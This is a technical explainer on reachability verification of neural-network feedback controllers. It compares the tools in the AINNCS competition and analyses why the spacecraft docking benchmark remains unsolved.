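| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 1 s | 40 s (40 steps) | Avoid | A nonlinear speed limit |
| Navigation task | 4 | Two of 2 × 64 | 0.2 s | 6 s (30 steps) | Avoid and reach | Two goals at once, and two ways of training |
| CartPole | 4 | Size not given | 0.02 s | 10 s (500 steps) | Reach and stay | Very frequent control steps and a tolerance of 0.001 |

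Several problems have more than one controller or starting condition, so CORA's results cover 23 instances. Eight of these belong to VerticalCAS, which therefore has a large effect on the percentage of instances solved.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The airplane has twelve, but it was easy to settle because its controller breaks the rule. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation within seven seconds. Problems with a known violation are also useful because they can expose an unsound tool. If a tool declared the airplane safe, either the tool or its model of the problem would have to contain an error.

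CartPole has only four state variables, but its network acts 500 times before the horizon ends, ten times as often as in any other problem with a long horizon. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent control steps loosen the over-approximations. In 2024, only the statistical tool GoTube verified CartPole as posed. CORA has since verified it for a smaller initial set, with each side cut to 40% of its original length and the four-dimensional volume to less than 3%.

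All the plants are defined in continuous time, but each problem also has a discrete-time version. The organisers derive it with the forward Euler method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during a time step Δt:

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt

This is an approximation, so the two versions describe slightly different systems. A proof for one does not automatically apply to the other.

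### VNN-COMP and the missing standard format

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the counterpart of AINNCS for networks without a plant. Its sixth edition took place in 2025. In its problems, the network runs only once, so there is no control period or horizon, and errors can't build up from one control step to the next.

Sasaki and colleagues describe the two competitions as complementary. Tools can analyse some networks in isolation that are much larger than those in AINNCS, which have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The communities also overlap. For example, CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, a verifier for networks alone, to closed loops.

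VNN-COMP has a standard input format. The network is stored in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and a second file in VNN-LIB format specifies the permitted inputs and the condition on the outputs. A tool that reads both files can start work on a problem without anyone having to interpret a written description.

In AINNCS, only the networks come in a standard format, and the organisers make exceptions for two of the TORA controllers. The plants are MATLAB functions from which each team extracts the equations, and the specifications are in a plain text file. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues planned to adopt VNN-LIB for the specifications. In 2026, the organisers still listed a standard format as a future improvement.

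A closed-loop problem contains more information than VNN-LIB covers. A complete file would also have to describe the plant, the control period, the horizon and any scaling between the network and the plant, and state when the property must hold. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single file for the feedback connection, the control period and the specification.

Without such a file, new entrants have to translate each problem by hand, which makes errors more likely. In 2024, the developers of CROWN-Reach noted that the competition computed the command of one TORA controller as 22·(N(x) − 0.5), although the written description gave it as 11·N(x). If the output neuron is a sigmoid, N(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the first formula gives commands between −11 and 11. With the second, the command is never negative, so the controller could push in only one direction. The 2026 description still contains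 the second formula.

The description of VerticalCAS has similar problems. It gives the advised climb rates in feet per second, so one advisory requires a climb of at least 1500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute. The error matters because the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies with the advisory, and the aircraft could never reach the printed rate within ten seconds. In the text, the time until the aircraft meet also decreases by one each second, but the accompanying formula adds one.

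Other definitions are ambiguous. The quadrotor has to reach a certain altitude and stay there, but the text doesn't say when within the five-second horizon it has to arrive. For attitude control, the text first says that the system should not reach an unsafe set, then that the aim is to show that this specification does not hold. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach are listed as having verified the problem. For immrax, the results table shows "falsified", but the text says that the tool verified it. A precise, machine-readable property would at least make clear what "verified" means here.

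The ONNX format has not removed all the difficulties with the networks either. Different programs produce slightly different versions of it, and some tools can't read every operation that scales a network's inputs or outputs. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported in both 2022 and 2024 that the docking controller had caused such problems.

A common format would also make it easier to test the tools on unseen problems, as the organisers proposed in 2024. At present, a team has to study each new problem before it can run its tool, so the problem is no longer unseen when the test begins.

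## How do the tools compute the states a system can reach?

Most closed-loop tools work one control step at a time up to the time horizon, computing sets that contain every state the system can reach. They differ mainly in how they represent these sets, which largely determines how fast the sets grow.

### One control step

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the procedure that most tools share. For the docking spacecraft, it works as follows:

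1. Start from a set X_k that contains every possible state at sample k. For k = 0, this is the initial box of positions and velocities.
2. Compute a set U_k that contains every command the network could give for a state in X_k, here every possible pair of thrust forces. This includes any scaling before or after the network.
3. Enclose all the states that the spacecraft could pass through in the next second, for every start in X_k and every constant thrust in U_k. This enclosure is called a flowpipe, and the part of it at the end of the second is X_{k+1}.
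4. Check the flowpipe against the speed limit and repeat from X_{k+1}.

The procedure is sound because if X_k contains every state the system can reach at step k, then X_{k+1} contains every state it can reach at step k+1. But the tool also carries any extra states in X_k into the next step. It then has to bound the network's output over states that the real system never reaches. This usually makes U_k larger, which makes X_{k+1} larger.

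### The link between state and command

In a system with a single state variable x, let the next state be x⁺ = x + u and the controller be u = −0.5x. Then x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step.

Now suppose that a tool follows the four steps with intervals. If x is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two intervals puts x⁺ between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper end combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the controller only gives that command at x = −1. At x = 1 it gives −0.5, which moves the state towards zero. The interval for the state therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, while the true set shrinks:

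| Step | True set | Interval result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 |
| 40 | ±0.000000000001 | ±11 million |

At the first step, the intervals for x and u are exact, so the error comes entirely from adding them as if they were independent. Researchers call this the dependency problem. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that this kind of analysis essentially treats the controller as an adversary, so it misses the controller's stabilising effect.

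The problem also occurs within a single formula. For x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the correct range of 0 to 4 for (x₁ + x₂)². For the equivalent expression x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², it gives −2 to 4, because it treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate quantity.

A tool can avoid most of the growth by keeping a formula for the command, even an approximate one, instead of only its exact range. Suppose the formula is u = −0.5x + e, where the error e is at most 0.01 in either direction. Then x⁺ = 0.5x + e. If the state is within ±r, the next state is within ±(0.5r + 0.01), so the enclosure shrinks towards ±0.02.

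Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of method. Range methods compute only a set that contains the states the system can reach. Functional methods also compute an approximate formula, with an error bound, for the current state in terms of the initial state. Functional methods take more computation, but they can handle larger initial sets and longer horizons.

### Wrapping

Enclosures can also grow without a controller. Suppose the state is a point in the plane and the system rotates it by 10 degrees at each step. A square of starting states then turns without changing size. If the tool can only store boxes with sides parallel to the axes, it has to enclose the tilted square in a box whose sides are longer by a factor of cos 10° + sin 10° ≈ 1.158.

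At the next step, the tool rotates this larger box, including its empty corners, and encloses it in a still larger one. This repeated growth is called the wrapping effect. After 36 steps, the real square has made a full turn, but the box is about 200 times as wide as the square.

The tool can avoid this error by waiting until after the last rotation to draw a box. Each rotation multiplies the state by a matrix, so the tool can multiply the 36 matrices together and apply the product to the original square. Here the product is the identity matrix, so the result is exactly the original square.

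Another way is to use a shape that can tilt. A zonotope is a set of the form

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_p·g_p, with each factor α_i between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors g_i are called generators. A square is a zonotope with two generators. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the tool only has to multiply c and the generators by it, so rotation adds no error.

### Bounds for a single neuron

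A network's weighted sums are linear, so a zonotope or a linear formula can represent them exactly. The activation functions are nonlinear, so tools usually enclose each one between two straight lines.

Take a ReLU neuron whose input y is between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron returns y, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0, so both cases are exact. The difficult case is l < 0 < u. The graph then runs flat to zero and rises from there, so the straight line between its endpoints lies above it:

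ReLU(y) ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l)

Any line αy with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, because αy is at most y for positive inputs and at most 0 for negative ones. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75y + 0.75. If α is also 0.75, the two lines are parallel, and the neuron's output is 0.75y + 0.375 with an error of at most 0.375. This form suits zonotopes because the error becomes one more generator.

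For tanh, the tool can choose a slope λ and look at the difference g(y) = tanh(y) − λy. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(y) − λ, which is zero where tanh(y) = ±√(1 − λ). The extreme values of g are therefore at these points or at the ends of the interval. For inputs between −1 and 1, the best slope is about 0.816. The difference is then ±0.055 at y = ±0.46 and almost the same size, with the opposite sign, at the ends. So

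0.816y − 0.055 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.816y + 0.055

For inputs between −3 and 3, the best slope is 0.44 and the error rises from 0.055 to 0.32. These errors are the uncertainties of ±0.055 N and ±0.32 N in the docking thrust. Between 1 and 3, tanh curves only downwards, so the line between its endpoints lies below it and the parallel tangent lies above it. These two lines are 0.092 apart, so the line midway between them approximates tanh to within ±0.046.

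To bound a whole network, a method such as CROWN combines these lines. If a later neuron gives a positive weight to an earlier one, CROWN uses the earlier neuron's upper line for the upper bound. If the weight is negative, it uses the lower line. It substitutes backwards in this way, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs x remain:

C₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂

The substitution preserves cancellations. For example, the network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) always outputs 1 for x between −0.5 and 0.5, because both neurons are active, and the linear bounds give exactly 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5, so it can only bound the output between 0 and 2. An improved version, α-CROWN, also adjusts α, the slope of each ReLU neuron's lower bound, to tighten the final bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor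 choice only makes the bound looser.

### Taylor models: JuliaReach and POLAR-Express

For x between −0.5 and 0.5, a Taylor model of sin(x) could be the polynomial x − x³/6 with an error interval of ±0.0003. To add or multiply Taylor models, a tool adds or multiplies their polynomials and moves terms above a chosen degree into the error interval.

The polynomial's variables can be the coordinates of the initial state. In the system above, with x₀ as the initial state, the Taylor model after three steps is 0.125·x₀, which preserves the link between state and command. For a differential equation, the tool expands the solution in both time and the initial state. It must then prove that its error interval contains the error throughout the time step.

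JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. According to Sasaki and colleagues, its users mainly adjust the error tolerance and the degrees at which it cuts off the Taylor expansion in time and in the state. Higher degrees give tighter sets but increase the computation time.

Each part of JuliaReach therefore uses a representation that suits it, but the tool has to convert between them at every sample. A zonotope has flat sides, so one that encloses a Taylor model with curved terms must be slightly larger than it. The conversion can also lose information about how the command depends on the state. Papers disagree somewhat about how much of this information is kept. Wang and colleagues count JuliaReach among the range methods, while Jafarpour and colleagues list it with the functional ones.

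POLAR-Express, the successor to the POLAR tool that took part in the 2022 competition, uses Taylor models throughout. It passes the Taylor model of the state through the network one layer at a time, so the command is also a polynomial in the initial state. Earlier functional methods treated the network as a single function and fitted a polynomial to samples of it. Wang and colleagues say those methods could not handle more than a few dimensions.

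POLAR-Express approximates each neuron's activation function with a polynomial. A Taylor polynomial doesn't work for ReLU on an interval that contains the corner at zero, so the tool can use a Bernstein polynomial, built from the function's values at evenly spaced points. For ReLU, this polynomial p is never below the function, and the gap is widest at zero, where it equals p(0). For an input y, p(y) − p(0)/2 therefore approximates the neuron's output with an error of at most p(0)/2.

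With inputs between −1 and 3, a Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 is the straight line from before, with its error of 0.375. Degree 2 reduces the error to 0.281 and degree 4 to 0.158. For other activation functions, the tool measures the error at many points and adds a margin, based on the function's maximum slope, because the error could be larger between them.

The polynomial that best approximates a single neuron does not always give the smallest error once the neuron's input is inserted. Wang and colleagues give an example with two polynomials for the sigmoid function, whose errors are at most 0.00019 and 0.00024. After they inserted the Taylor model of the neuron's input, the error grew to about 0.048 for the first polynomial and 0.025 for the second. POLAR-Express therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and chooses between them after this insertion.

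Wrapping can also affect Taylor models, because their error intervals together form a box. POLAR-Express reduces the wrapping with the same remedy as for the rotating square. It stores each error interval with the matrices that later layers apply to it, and multiplies those matrices together before computing a new interval.

### Polynomial zonotopes: CORA

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes to represent sets for both the plant and the network. A polynomial zonotope is like an ordinary zonotope except that its terms can contain powers and products of the factors. For example, it can exactly represent the arc formed by the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1, while the smallest axis-parallel box around that arc has an area of 2.

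Some factors appear in several coordinates and represent how those coordinates depend on each other, while others appear in only one term and represent errors. In the example system, the state could be x = α and the command u = −0.5α + 0.01β, where β is the error factor. When CORA adds the two, the α terms combine to 0.5α. Wang and colleagues still classify CORA as a range method, because its factors are not the same variables as the initial state.

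Every step adds error terms, which would eventually make the set's description too large to store. Tools that use polynomial zonotopes therefore merge the less important terms into simpler ones from time to time. The merged set still contains all the states, but it loses the relationships those terms expressed, so some wrapping returns.

No polynomial can represent a tanh or sigmoid neuron exactly, so each such neuron adds an error whose size depends on how the tool chooses the polynomial. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, warn against Taylor polynomials for wide sets. The Taylor series of tanh around zero, y − y³/3 + 2y⁵/15 − …, converges only for inputs between about −1.57 and 1.57. At y = 3, stopping after one, two or three terms gives 3, −6 and 26.4, although tanh(3) is 0.995.

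Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which they fit to the whole interval rather than to its centre. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. They also report that switching let them prove closed-loop specifications whose results had been unknown. If all the functions are polynomials, the choice makes no difference. In the docking problem, where the plant is linear, Chebyshev polynomials could help only with the network.

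### Linear bounds with Taylor models: CROWN-Reach

CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, which it computes with the Flow* library. CROWN or α-CROWN first bounds the command between two linear functions of the current state. The current state is represented by a Taylor model, so the tool can substitute it into these functions to get a formula for the command in the Taylor model's variables.

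In the example system, the linear bounds on the controller are exact, so CROWN-Reach would find that the state halves. For their experiments, Wang and colleagues built a baseline that combines the same components more simply. It passes only the range of the commands to Flow*, so it suffers from the dependency problem even though both components are good.

A linear bound cannot follow the bends in a network's response. When the set of states is small, the response is almost straight and the bound adds little error. When the set is wide, the error grows because many neurons are in the part of their range where two lines fit badly. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds despite this error for speed, since a graphics processor can compute them for many sets at once. The Taylor models still run on ordinary processors.

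### Intervals and polytopes: immrax

For a box of states, immrax tracks only the lower and upper limits of each variable. It turns the system's n differential equations into 2n equations for these limits, called an embedding system, and simulates that system once. The docking problem has four state variables, so its embedding system has eight.

The method exploits the fact that a continuous trajectory can only leave a box through one of its faces. To find out how fast the upper limit of x₁ has to move, the tool only needs to consider states where x₁ is at this limit. Jafarpour and colleagues, two of whom develop immrax, show how much this helps with a small linear example:

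x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂

x₂' = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

The tools look for a box |x₁| ≤ a, |x₂| ≤ b that no trajectory can leave. Such a box should be easy to find because the system is stable even without the controller, which only makes it converge faster.

If the analysis uses the controller's full range of commands, there is no such box. At the point x₁ = 0, x₂ = b, the controller gives the command −3b, which pushes the state inwards. But the range also includes +3b, the command for the opposite point, which would push the state out of the box.

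If the analysis only permits commands that occur on the face x₂ = b, the state moves outwards at a rate of at most a + 3a − 5b. This is never positive if a is at most 1.25b. The analysis still treats x₁ in the plant and x₁ in the controller as separate quantities. Combining x₁ − 3x₁ into −2x₁ reduces the maximum rate to 2a − 5b, so the box can be up to 2.5 times as wide as it is high. (In both cases, a must also be at least 0.5b to prevent the state from leaving through the other two faces.)

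The most precise version needs linear bounds on the network, which immrax computes with CROWN, and bounds on how strongly the plant reacts to each variable. It still encloses the states in boxes, so wrapping error remains. Jafarpour and colleagues note that even with the best possible bounds on every rate of change, the error can be proportional to the size of the initial box.

In the competition, immrax therefore also uses a method based on polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. It approximates the system by a linear one around a central trajectory and turns the faces with this linear motion. For example, if the set of states were a rotating square, the polytope could rotate with it, so the method wouldn't have to use a larger box at each step.

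### Mixed-integer programs: OVERTVerify and OvertPoly

OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, which are not among the competition's entrants, translate several steps of the loop into one optimisation problem. A solver looks for the highest or lowest value a state variable can take. The constraints are linear, but some variables must be 0 or 1.

For a ReLU neuron with input y between l and u and output z, the constraints are

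z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·δ, z ≤ y − l·(1 − δ), where δ is 0 or 1

The constraints force the neuron's output z to equal its input y if the 0-or-1 variable δ is 1, and to equal 0 if δ is 0. This describes the neuron exactly, unlike the two straight lines. For the plant's nonlinear terms, OvertPoly builds a grid over the states and bounds each term by flat pieces between the grid points. It uses more 0-or-1 variables to select the piece.

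Because all the steps share one set of variables, the tools keep every link between states and commands at different times. The only error comes from the flat pieces used to enclose the plant's dynamics. However, each 0-or-1 variable can double the number of combinations, and a network with 512 ReLU neurons over 40 steps would need up to 20,480 of these variables.

The encoding also works only for piecewise-linear activation functions, so neither tool supports the docking network, which uses tanh. In the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, the two tools supported only four of twelve competition instances.

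### Splitting and branch-and-bound

These methods are all more precise on smaller sets, so a tool that fails on the whole initial set can divide it and analyse each piece separately. The proof is complete if the tool verifies every piece.

Splitting a neuron's input interval helps because activation functions are closer to straight lines over short intervals. Between −3 and 3, the linear approximation of a tanh neuron has an error of ±0.32. If the tool divides this interval into thirds, the error falls to ±0.055 in the middle third and ±0.046 in the outer two. For a ReLU neuron, the approximation becomes exact if the tool splits the input at zero.

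However, splitting is a poor remedy for the dependency problem. In the example system, if an interval method divides the initial set into 1,000 pieces, each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and spans about ±11,000 after 40 steps. Keeping the pieces below ±1 would take 11 million of them, even with only one state variable. For bounds on a single function, Jafarpour and colleagues describe a general pattern in which halving the set roughly halves the surplus for basic interval methods and quarters it for methods that use the function's slope.

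The number of pieces also rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving each side of the four-dimensional docking box gives 16 pieces, and halving them again gives 256. Tools therefore often divide only where necessary. For the navigation task, for example, immrax's standard settings divide the starting positions into a 15 by 15 grid. CORA can divide recursively, splitting only the pieces for which it has not yet found a proof.

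Branch-and-bound turns this into a systematic search. The program keeps a list of pieces and computes bounds for each one. If the bounds prove the specification for a piece, it removes that piece. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the piece and adds the parts to the list. It can halve the longest side or split along the variable it estimates has the greatest effect on the bound.

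The program can also split on a ReLU neuron instead of the set of states, handling the cases where the neuron's input is positive separately from those where it is negative. CROWN bounds each neuron separately, so this condition does not automatically tighten the linear bounds. An extension called β-CROWN builds the condition into the bounds. Together with α-CROWN, it forms the basis of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that CROWN-Reach extends to closed loops.

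### CLIPPER: one graph for plant and network

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues presented CLIPPER, which applies branch-and-bound to the network and the plant together. It represents the whole run as one graph, in which the state at each step feeds into both the controller and the plant, and their outputs give the next state. CLIPPER can pass linear bounds backwards through the graph to bound a late state with linear functions of the initial state. It therefore preserves dependencies between steps, as the mixed-integer tools do, but it also works with tanh and sigmoid neurons and runs on a graphics processor.

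CROWN already provides linear bounds for the neurons. For the plant, CLIPPER starts with the same kind of grid as OvertPoly but replaces the many flat pieces with one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. It can choose any slope, and then shifts the upper bound until it lies above all the grid values and the lower bound until it lies below them.

Suppose the plant contains the term x² for x between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2. The line 2x is at or above all the upper grid values. The pieces of the lower bound have the values −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75 at the grid points, and the highest line of slope 2 that stays at or below them is 2x − 1.25. The band between the two lines is 1.25 wide. If CLIPPER splits at x = 1, it can use the lines x and x − 0.25 on the left half, which makes the band only 0.25 wide. Lines of slope 3 give a band of the same width on the right half.

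CLIPPER first makes a quick pass that encloses the states at each step in a box. It needs these boxes because the lines it chooses for a neuron or a plant term depend on the range of the inputs. If the boxes are not tight enough for a proof, it makes the slower pass that keeps the links between steps. This pass still uses lines based on the first pass's boxes, so very wide boxes also loosen its bounds.

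Its most unusual feature is that it can split the set of states at an intermediate time. For example, it might separate trajectories with a speed below 0.3 at step 15 from those with a higher speed. Every trajectory belongs to at least one of the two groups, so it is enough to prove the specification for both. The split tightens the bounds from step 15 onwards, where a wide set would otherwise cause large errors. A tool that divides the initial set instead might need many more pieces to get the same separation, because states that are close at step 15 may have come from very different starting points.

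Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the unicycle and attitude control problems, with 96 pieces in each case. When CLIPPER could also split sets at intermediate times, the volume of the final set was smaller by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 than when it could split only the initial set, but the computation took 15% to 25% longer.

CLIPPER can split either a state variable or a neuron, and it chooses the split that it estimates will improve the bound most. On the competition problems, it never split a neuron. The developers say this is because the networks are small and most of the error came from the plant. In the unicycle problem, only 7 of the 500 neurons had inputs that could be either positive or negative.

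CLIPPER's main weakness is that it still reports each reachable set as a box. In its developers' comparison, it found the smallest final set for only two of the twelve instances, compared with six for CORA. CORA was also faster on the unicycle and both navigation controllers, where the vehicle's turning rotates the set. Akinwande and colleagues say the likely reason is wrapping, which CLIPPER has to offset with more splits.

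### Finding and confirming a violation

On most problems, CORA first looks for a run that violates the specification, because finding one makes the search for a proof unnecessary. CROWN-Reach also has a component that samples individual runs.

To rule out numerical error, CORA and JuliaReach confirm a violation by applying their set-based method to the single starting point, which produces a very thin flowpipe that is guaranteed to contain the true trajectory. If the entire flowpipe is inside the unsafe set at some moment, the trajectory must be too, which proves the violation. If only part of the flowpipe is inside, the test is inconclusive.

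This works even on problems where the same method fails to produce a proof, because an enclosure around a single point starts with almost no width. In the interval example, the enclosure grew 11 million times as wide in 40 steps. An enclosure that started with only a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁵ would end up about 10⁻⁸ wide.

To refute a reach property, a tool has to show that the run misses the goal at every permitted time, so it must check the whole flowpipe. In the discrete-time versions of the problems, a formula gives the next state directly, so there is no solver error, and only rounding could make the simulated run differ from the real one.

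## Why does the docking problem remain unsolved in the competition?

In the 2026 competition, no tool proved that the docking controller keeps to the speed limit or found a counterexample. Sasaki and colleagues report two attempts. CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. Its simulated runs looked stable, but its over-approximation "explodes over time". JuliaReach also returned "unknown", which its developers attribute to a lack of precision. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no docking entry, and the 2026 report does not explain why.

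JuliaReach did prove the property for a smaller initial set. The position ranges are the same, but each velocity component starts between −0.14 and 0.14 m/s instead of −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. Halving both velocity ranges leaves a quarter of the original volume. The proof took about 7 s.

The results table also lists 7.5 s next to JuliaReach's "unknown". The quadrotor entry is similar, with 9.5 s next to "unknown" and a proof for a smaller set in 10 s. Both times in the table are therefore probably for the smaller sets, so it is unclear how long JuliaReach ran on the full docking problem.

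The docking problem has remained unsolved in every edition of the competition since it first appeared in 2022. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported slightly faster times for CORA and NNV on some problems, but docking was still unsolved. The initial set has been the same since at least 2025. Akinwande and colleagues took their version from that year's competition, and its ranges match those of the 2026 version, so the lack of progress since then is not due to a harder task.

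### The discrete-time test

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on discrete-time versions of the competition problems. On docking, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and their own tool, CLIPPER, gave inconclusive results. The other two, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, do not support tanh networks. The comparison did not include JuliaReach.

For docking, the discrete-time version is very close to the original. It uses the forward Euler method with a one-second step, which leaves out the distance the thrust adds during that second. At full thrust, that distance is 0.04 m per step on each axis. With the same thrust commands, the two versions differ by at most 1.7 m per axis after 40 steps, which changes the speed limit by less than 0.005 m/s.

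The discrete-time plant is also exactly linear, so a tool can compute the next state without error once it knows the thrust. All the error must therefore come from enclosing the network's output, the shapes that represent the sets, or the final check against the speed limit. Docking differs from problems such as the unicycle, where CLIPPER's developers found that most of the error came from the plant.

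Some of the four failures are more informative than others. CROWN-Reach was inconclusive on eight of the twelve instances in this comparison, but it settled seven of those eight in the 2026 competition. For the comparison, Akinwande and colleagues had to replace its continuous-time integration and add settings for problems that its developers had not configured, presumably including docking. All four tools also failed on the quadrotor, which CORA and CROWN-Reach verify in the competition.

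CORA's failure is stronger evidence because Akinwande and colleagues took the settings from CORA's own competition scripts and let it split the initial set recursively. Splitting, at least the way CORA does it, was apparently not enough. However, they use the same symbol for runs that ended in an error and runs that were too imprecise, and they do not report how many pieces CORA analysed.

### The curved speed limit

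Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification. They describe the plant and the controller as fairly simple and point out that docking is the only problem in the competition with a nonlinear specification. Both sides of the speed-limit inequality contain a square root, while the other problems' specifications are boxes or linear inequalities on the state.

The organisers' explanation does not fit CORA's result. A reachability tool computes its sets from the initial set, the network and the plant, and uses the specification only to check them, so a curved speed limit can make the check imprecise but does not affect how the sets grow. JuliaReach's proof for the smaller set is further evidence against the explanation, because it uses the same curved limit.

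A tool can also replace the limit with linear inequalities at little cost. (This calculation and those below follow from the problem's definition and do not come from the competition reports.) The distance from the chief is at least (s_x + s_y)/√2, with equality where s_x = s_y. For the speed, a tool can measure the velocity along 400 evenly spaced directions e_i, as Mandal and colleagues do. The deputy obeys the limit if, for every direction,

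v·e_i ≤ cos(π/400) · (0.2 + 2n·(s_x + s_y)/√2)

Each of these inequalities is linear in the four state variables. At the nearest corner of the initial set, where the margin is smallest, the replacement reduces the margin by about 0.00001 m/s. The largest reduction within the initial set is 0.005 m/s, at positions such as (70, 106), where the margin is at least 0.065 m/s. The reduction can grow later if the deputy moves further from the line s_x = s_y, but a tool could make it smaller by splitting the set by position.

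The curved limit could still explain why two teams list no docking result. If a tool only accepts linear specifications, its developers have to derive a replacement like this one by hand.

### The thin starting margin

The smallest starting margin is 0.007 m/s in the competition instance and 0.205 m/s in JuliaReach's smaller set. If a tool uses only the fact that the thrust on each axis stays between −1 and 1 N, its over-approximation crosses the limit after 0.06 s in the competition instance and after 1.7 s for the smaller set. The tool can therefore verify the first control step for the smaller set without any information about the network.

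The thin margin alone could therefore explain JuliaReach's "unknown". Its over-approximation might stay fairly tight for all 40 seconds and still exceed the limit by a few millimetres per second near one corner of the initial set.

A thin starting margin cannot explain CORA's result, because it does not make the computed sets grow. In 40 seconds, a deputy that obeys the speed limit can move at most about 21 m along either axis, so s_x stays between about 49 and 127 m. CORA's developers plot s_x on an axis from −50 to 200 m, which suggests that the computed set is far wider than the range the deputy can reach. A set that wide would probably cross the speed limit even if the starting margin were 0.2 m/s.

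Only about 0.1% of the initial set, by volume, is within 0.05 m/s of the limit. These states are all fast and fairly close to the chief. If their thin margin were the only obstacle, a tool could divide this small region finely and analyse the rest in larger pieces.

### A wide set, a curved network and repeated steps

At its nearest corner, the initial set includes 61% of the velocities that the speed limit permits, from flying almost straight at the chief to flying directly away from it. A useful controller should respond very differently across this range, and a verification tool has to enclose all of those responses at once. JuliaReach's smaller initial set includes 15% of the permitted velocities.

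The error of this enclosure grows quickly with the width of the set. When a tool replaces a smooth curve with a straight line over a short interval, halving the interval typically cuts the error to a quarter. For tanh around zero, the error falls even more, from ±0.055 for inputs between −1 and 1 to ±0.009 for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The positions in JuliaReach's smaller set are as uncertain as before, so the neurons' input ranges shrink by less than half, but the errors should still fall considerably.

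Repeated steps can turn such a difference into a sharp threshold. Suppose that the velocity is within ±r of some central value and that the enclosure changes at each control step according to

r⁺ = 0.9r + 0.5r²

The first term represents a controller that reduces differences in velocity by 10% per step. The second is the tool's error, which grows with the square of the width. The numbers 0.9 and 0.5 are only illustrative and do not describe the docking network. The enclosure shrinks when r is below 0.2, because the controller's effect is stronger than the error, and grows when r is above 0.2.

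Starting from r = 0.14, the enclosure is narrower than ±0.01 after 40 steps. From r = 0.28, it exceeds ±1 after 12 steps and ±15 after 16. A tool with similar errors would prove the property for the smaller set, but its enclosure for the full set would grow too large for a proof, even though the controller and plant are the same. This would explain both CORA's growing set and JuliaReach's proof.

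The thrust limit may not stop the growth. Real thrust never exceeds 1 N per axis, but the lines that enclose tanh can go beyond that. For inputs between −3 and 3, the band 0.44y ± 0.32 reaches 1.64 at y = 3. The tool carries these impossible commands into the next step unless it separately restricts the thrust to between −1 and 1 N.

Without thrust, the deputy's velocity hardly changes, so the initial spread of 0.56 m/s on each axis would widen the range of positions by 22 m over 40 seconds. Only the controller can bring trajectories closer together, so the tool must enclose the controller's response tightly enough to capture this effect.

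Neither the number of control steps nor the number of neurons in the docking problem is unusual by itself. The cruise control, unicycle and quadrotor problems each have 50 control steps, compared with 40 for docking, and at least two tools verify each of them. The unicycle network has 500 neurons, almost as many as the docking network's 512 hidden neurons.

However, the two networks differ in how much error they can cause. In CLIPPER's first pass, all but seven of the unicycle's ReLU neurons operated in a range that a tool can represent exactly. A tanh neuron is curved everywhere, so all 512 neurons in the docking network add some error. The initial sets also differ in size. The unicycle's initial speed varies by only 0.01 and its heading by 0.01 radians.

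The navigation task suggests that how a network is trained may matter more than its size. The docking network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, as was the navigation controller that is harder to verify. Its output may therefore vary sharply between nearby states, which would make wide sets especially hard to analyze.

JuliaReach has a similar problem with the quadrotor. It fails on the competition's initial set, where six variables range from −0.4 to 0.4, but succeeds if they range from −0.004 to 0.004. The quadrotor's specification is linear, so a curved limit cannot explain the failure. The initial set has to shrink a hundredfold on six sides for the quadrotor but only by half on two sides for docking, which suggests that JuliaReach is much closer to solving docking.

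The docking problem most likely remains unsolved because the width of the initial set, the network's curvature and the repeated steps together cause the growth that CORA's developers report. The thin margin would remain an obstacle even if a tool stopped the growth. The curved limit probably matters least. This ranking is more certain for CORA than for JuliaReach, because Sasaki and colleagues do not say how JuliaReach's sets develop on the full problem.

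### The property could be false

All these explanations assume that the controller obeys the limit. If it does not, no sound tool can prove that it does. The developers of CORA and JuliaReach both report no sign of a violation in their simulations, but ordinary random simulations are a weak test here because only about one run in a thousand begins within 0.05 m/s of the limit when starting states are sampled uniformly from the initial set.

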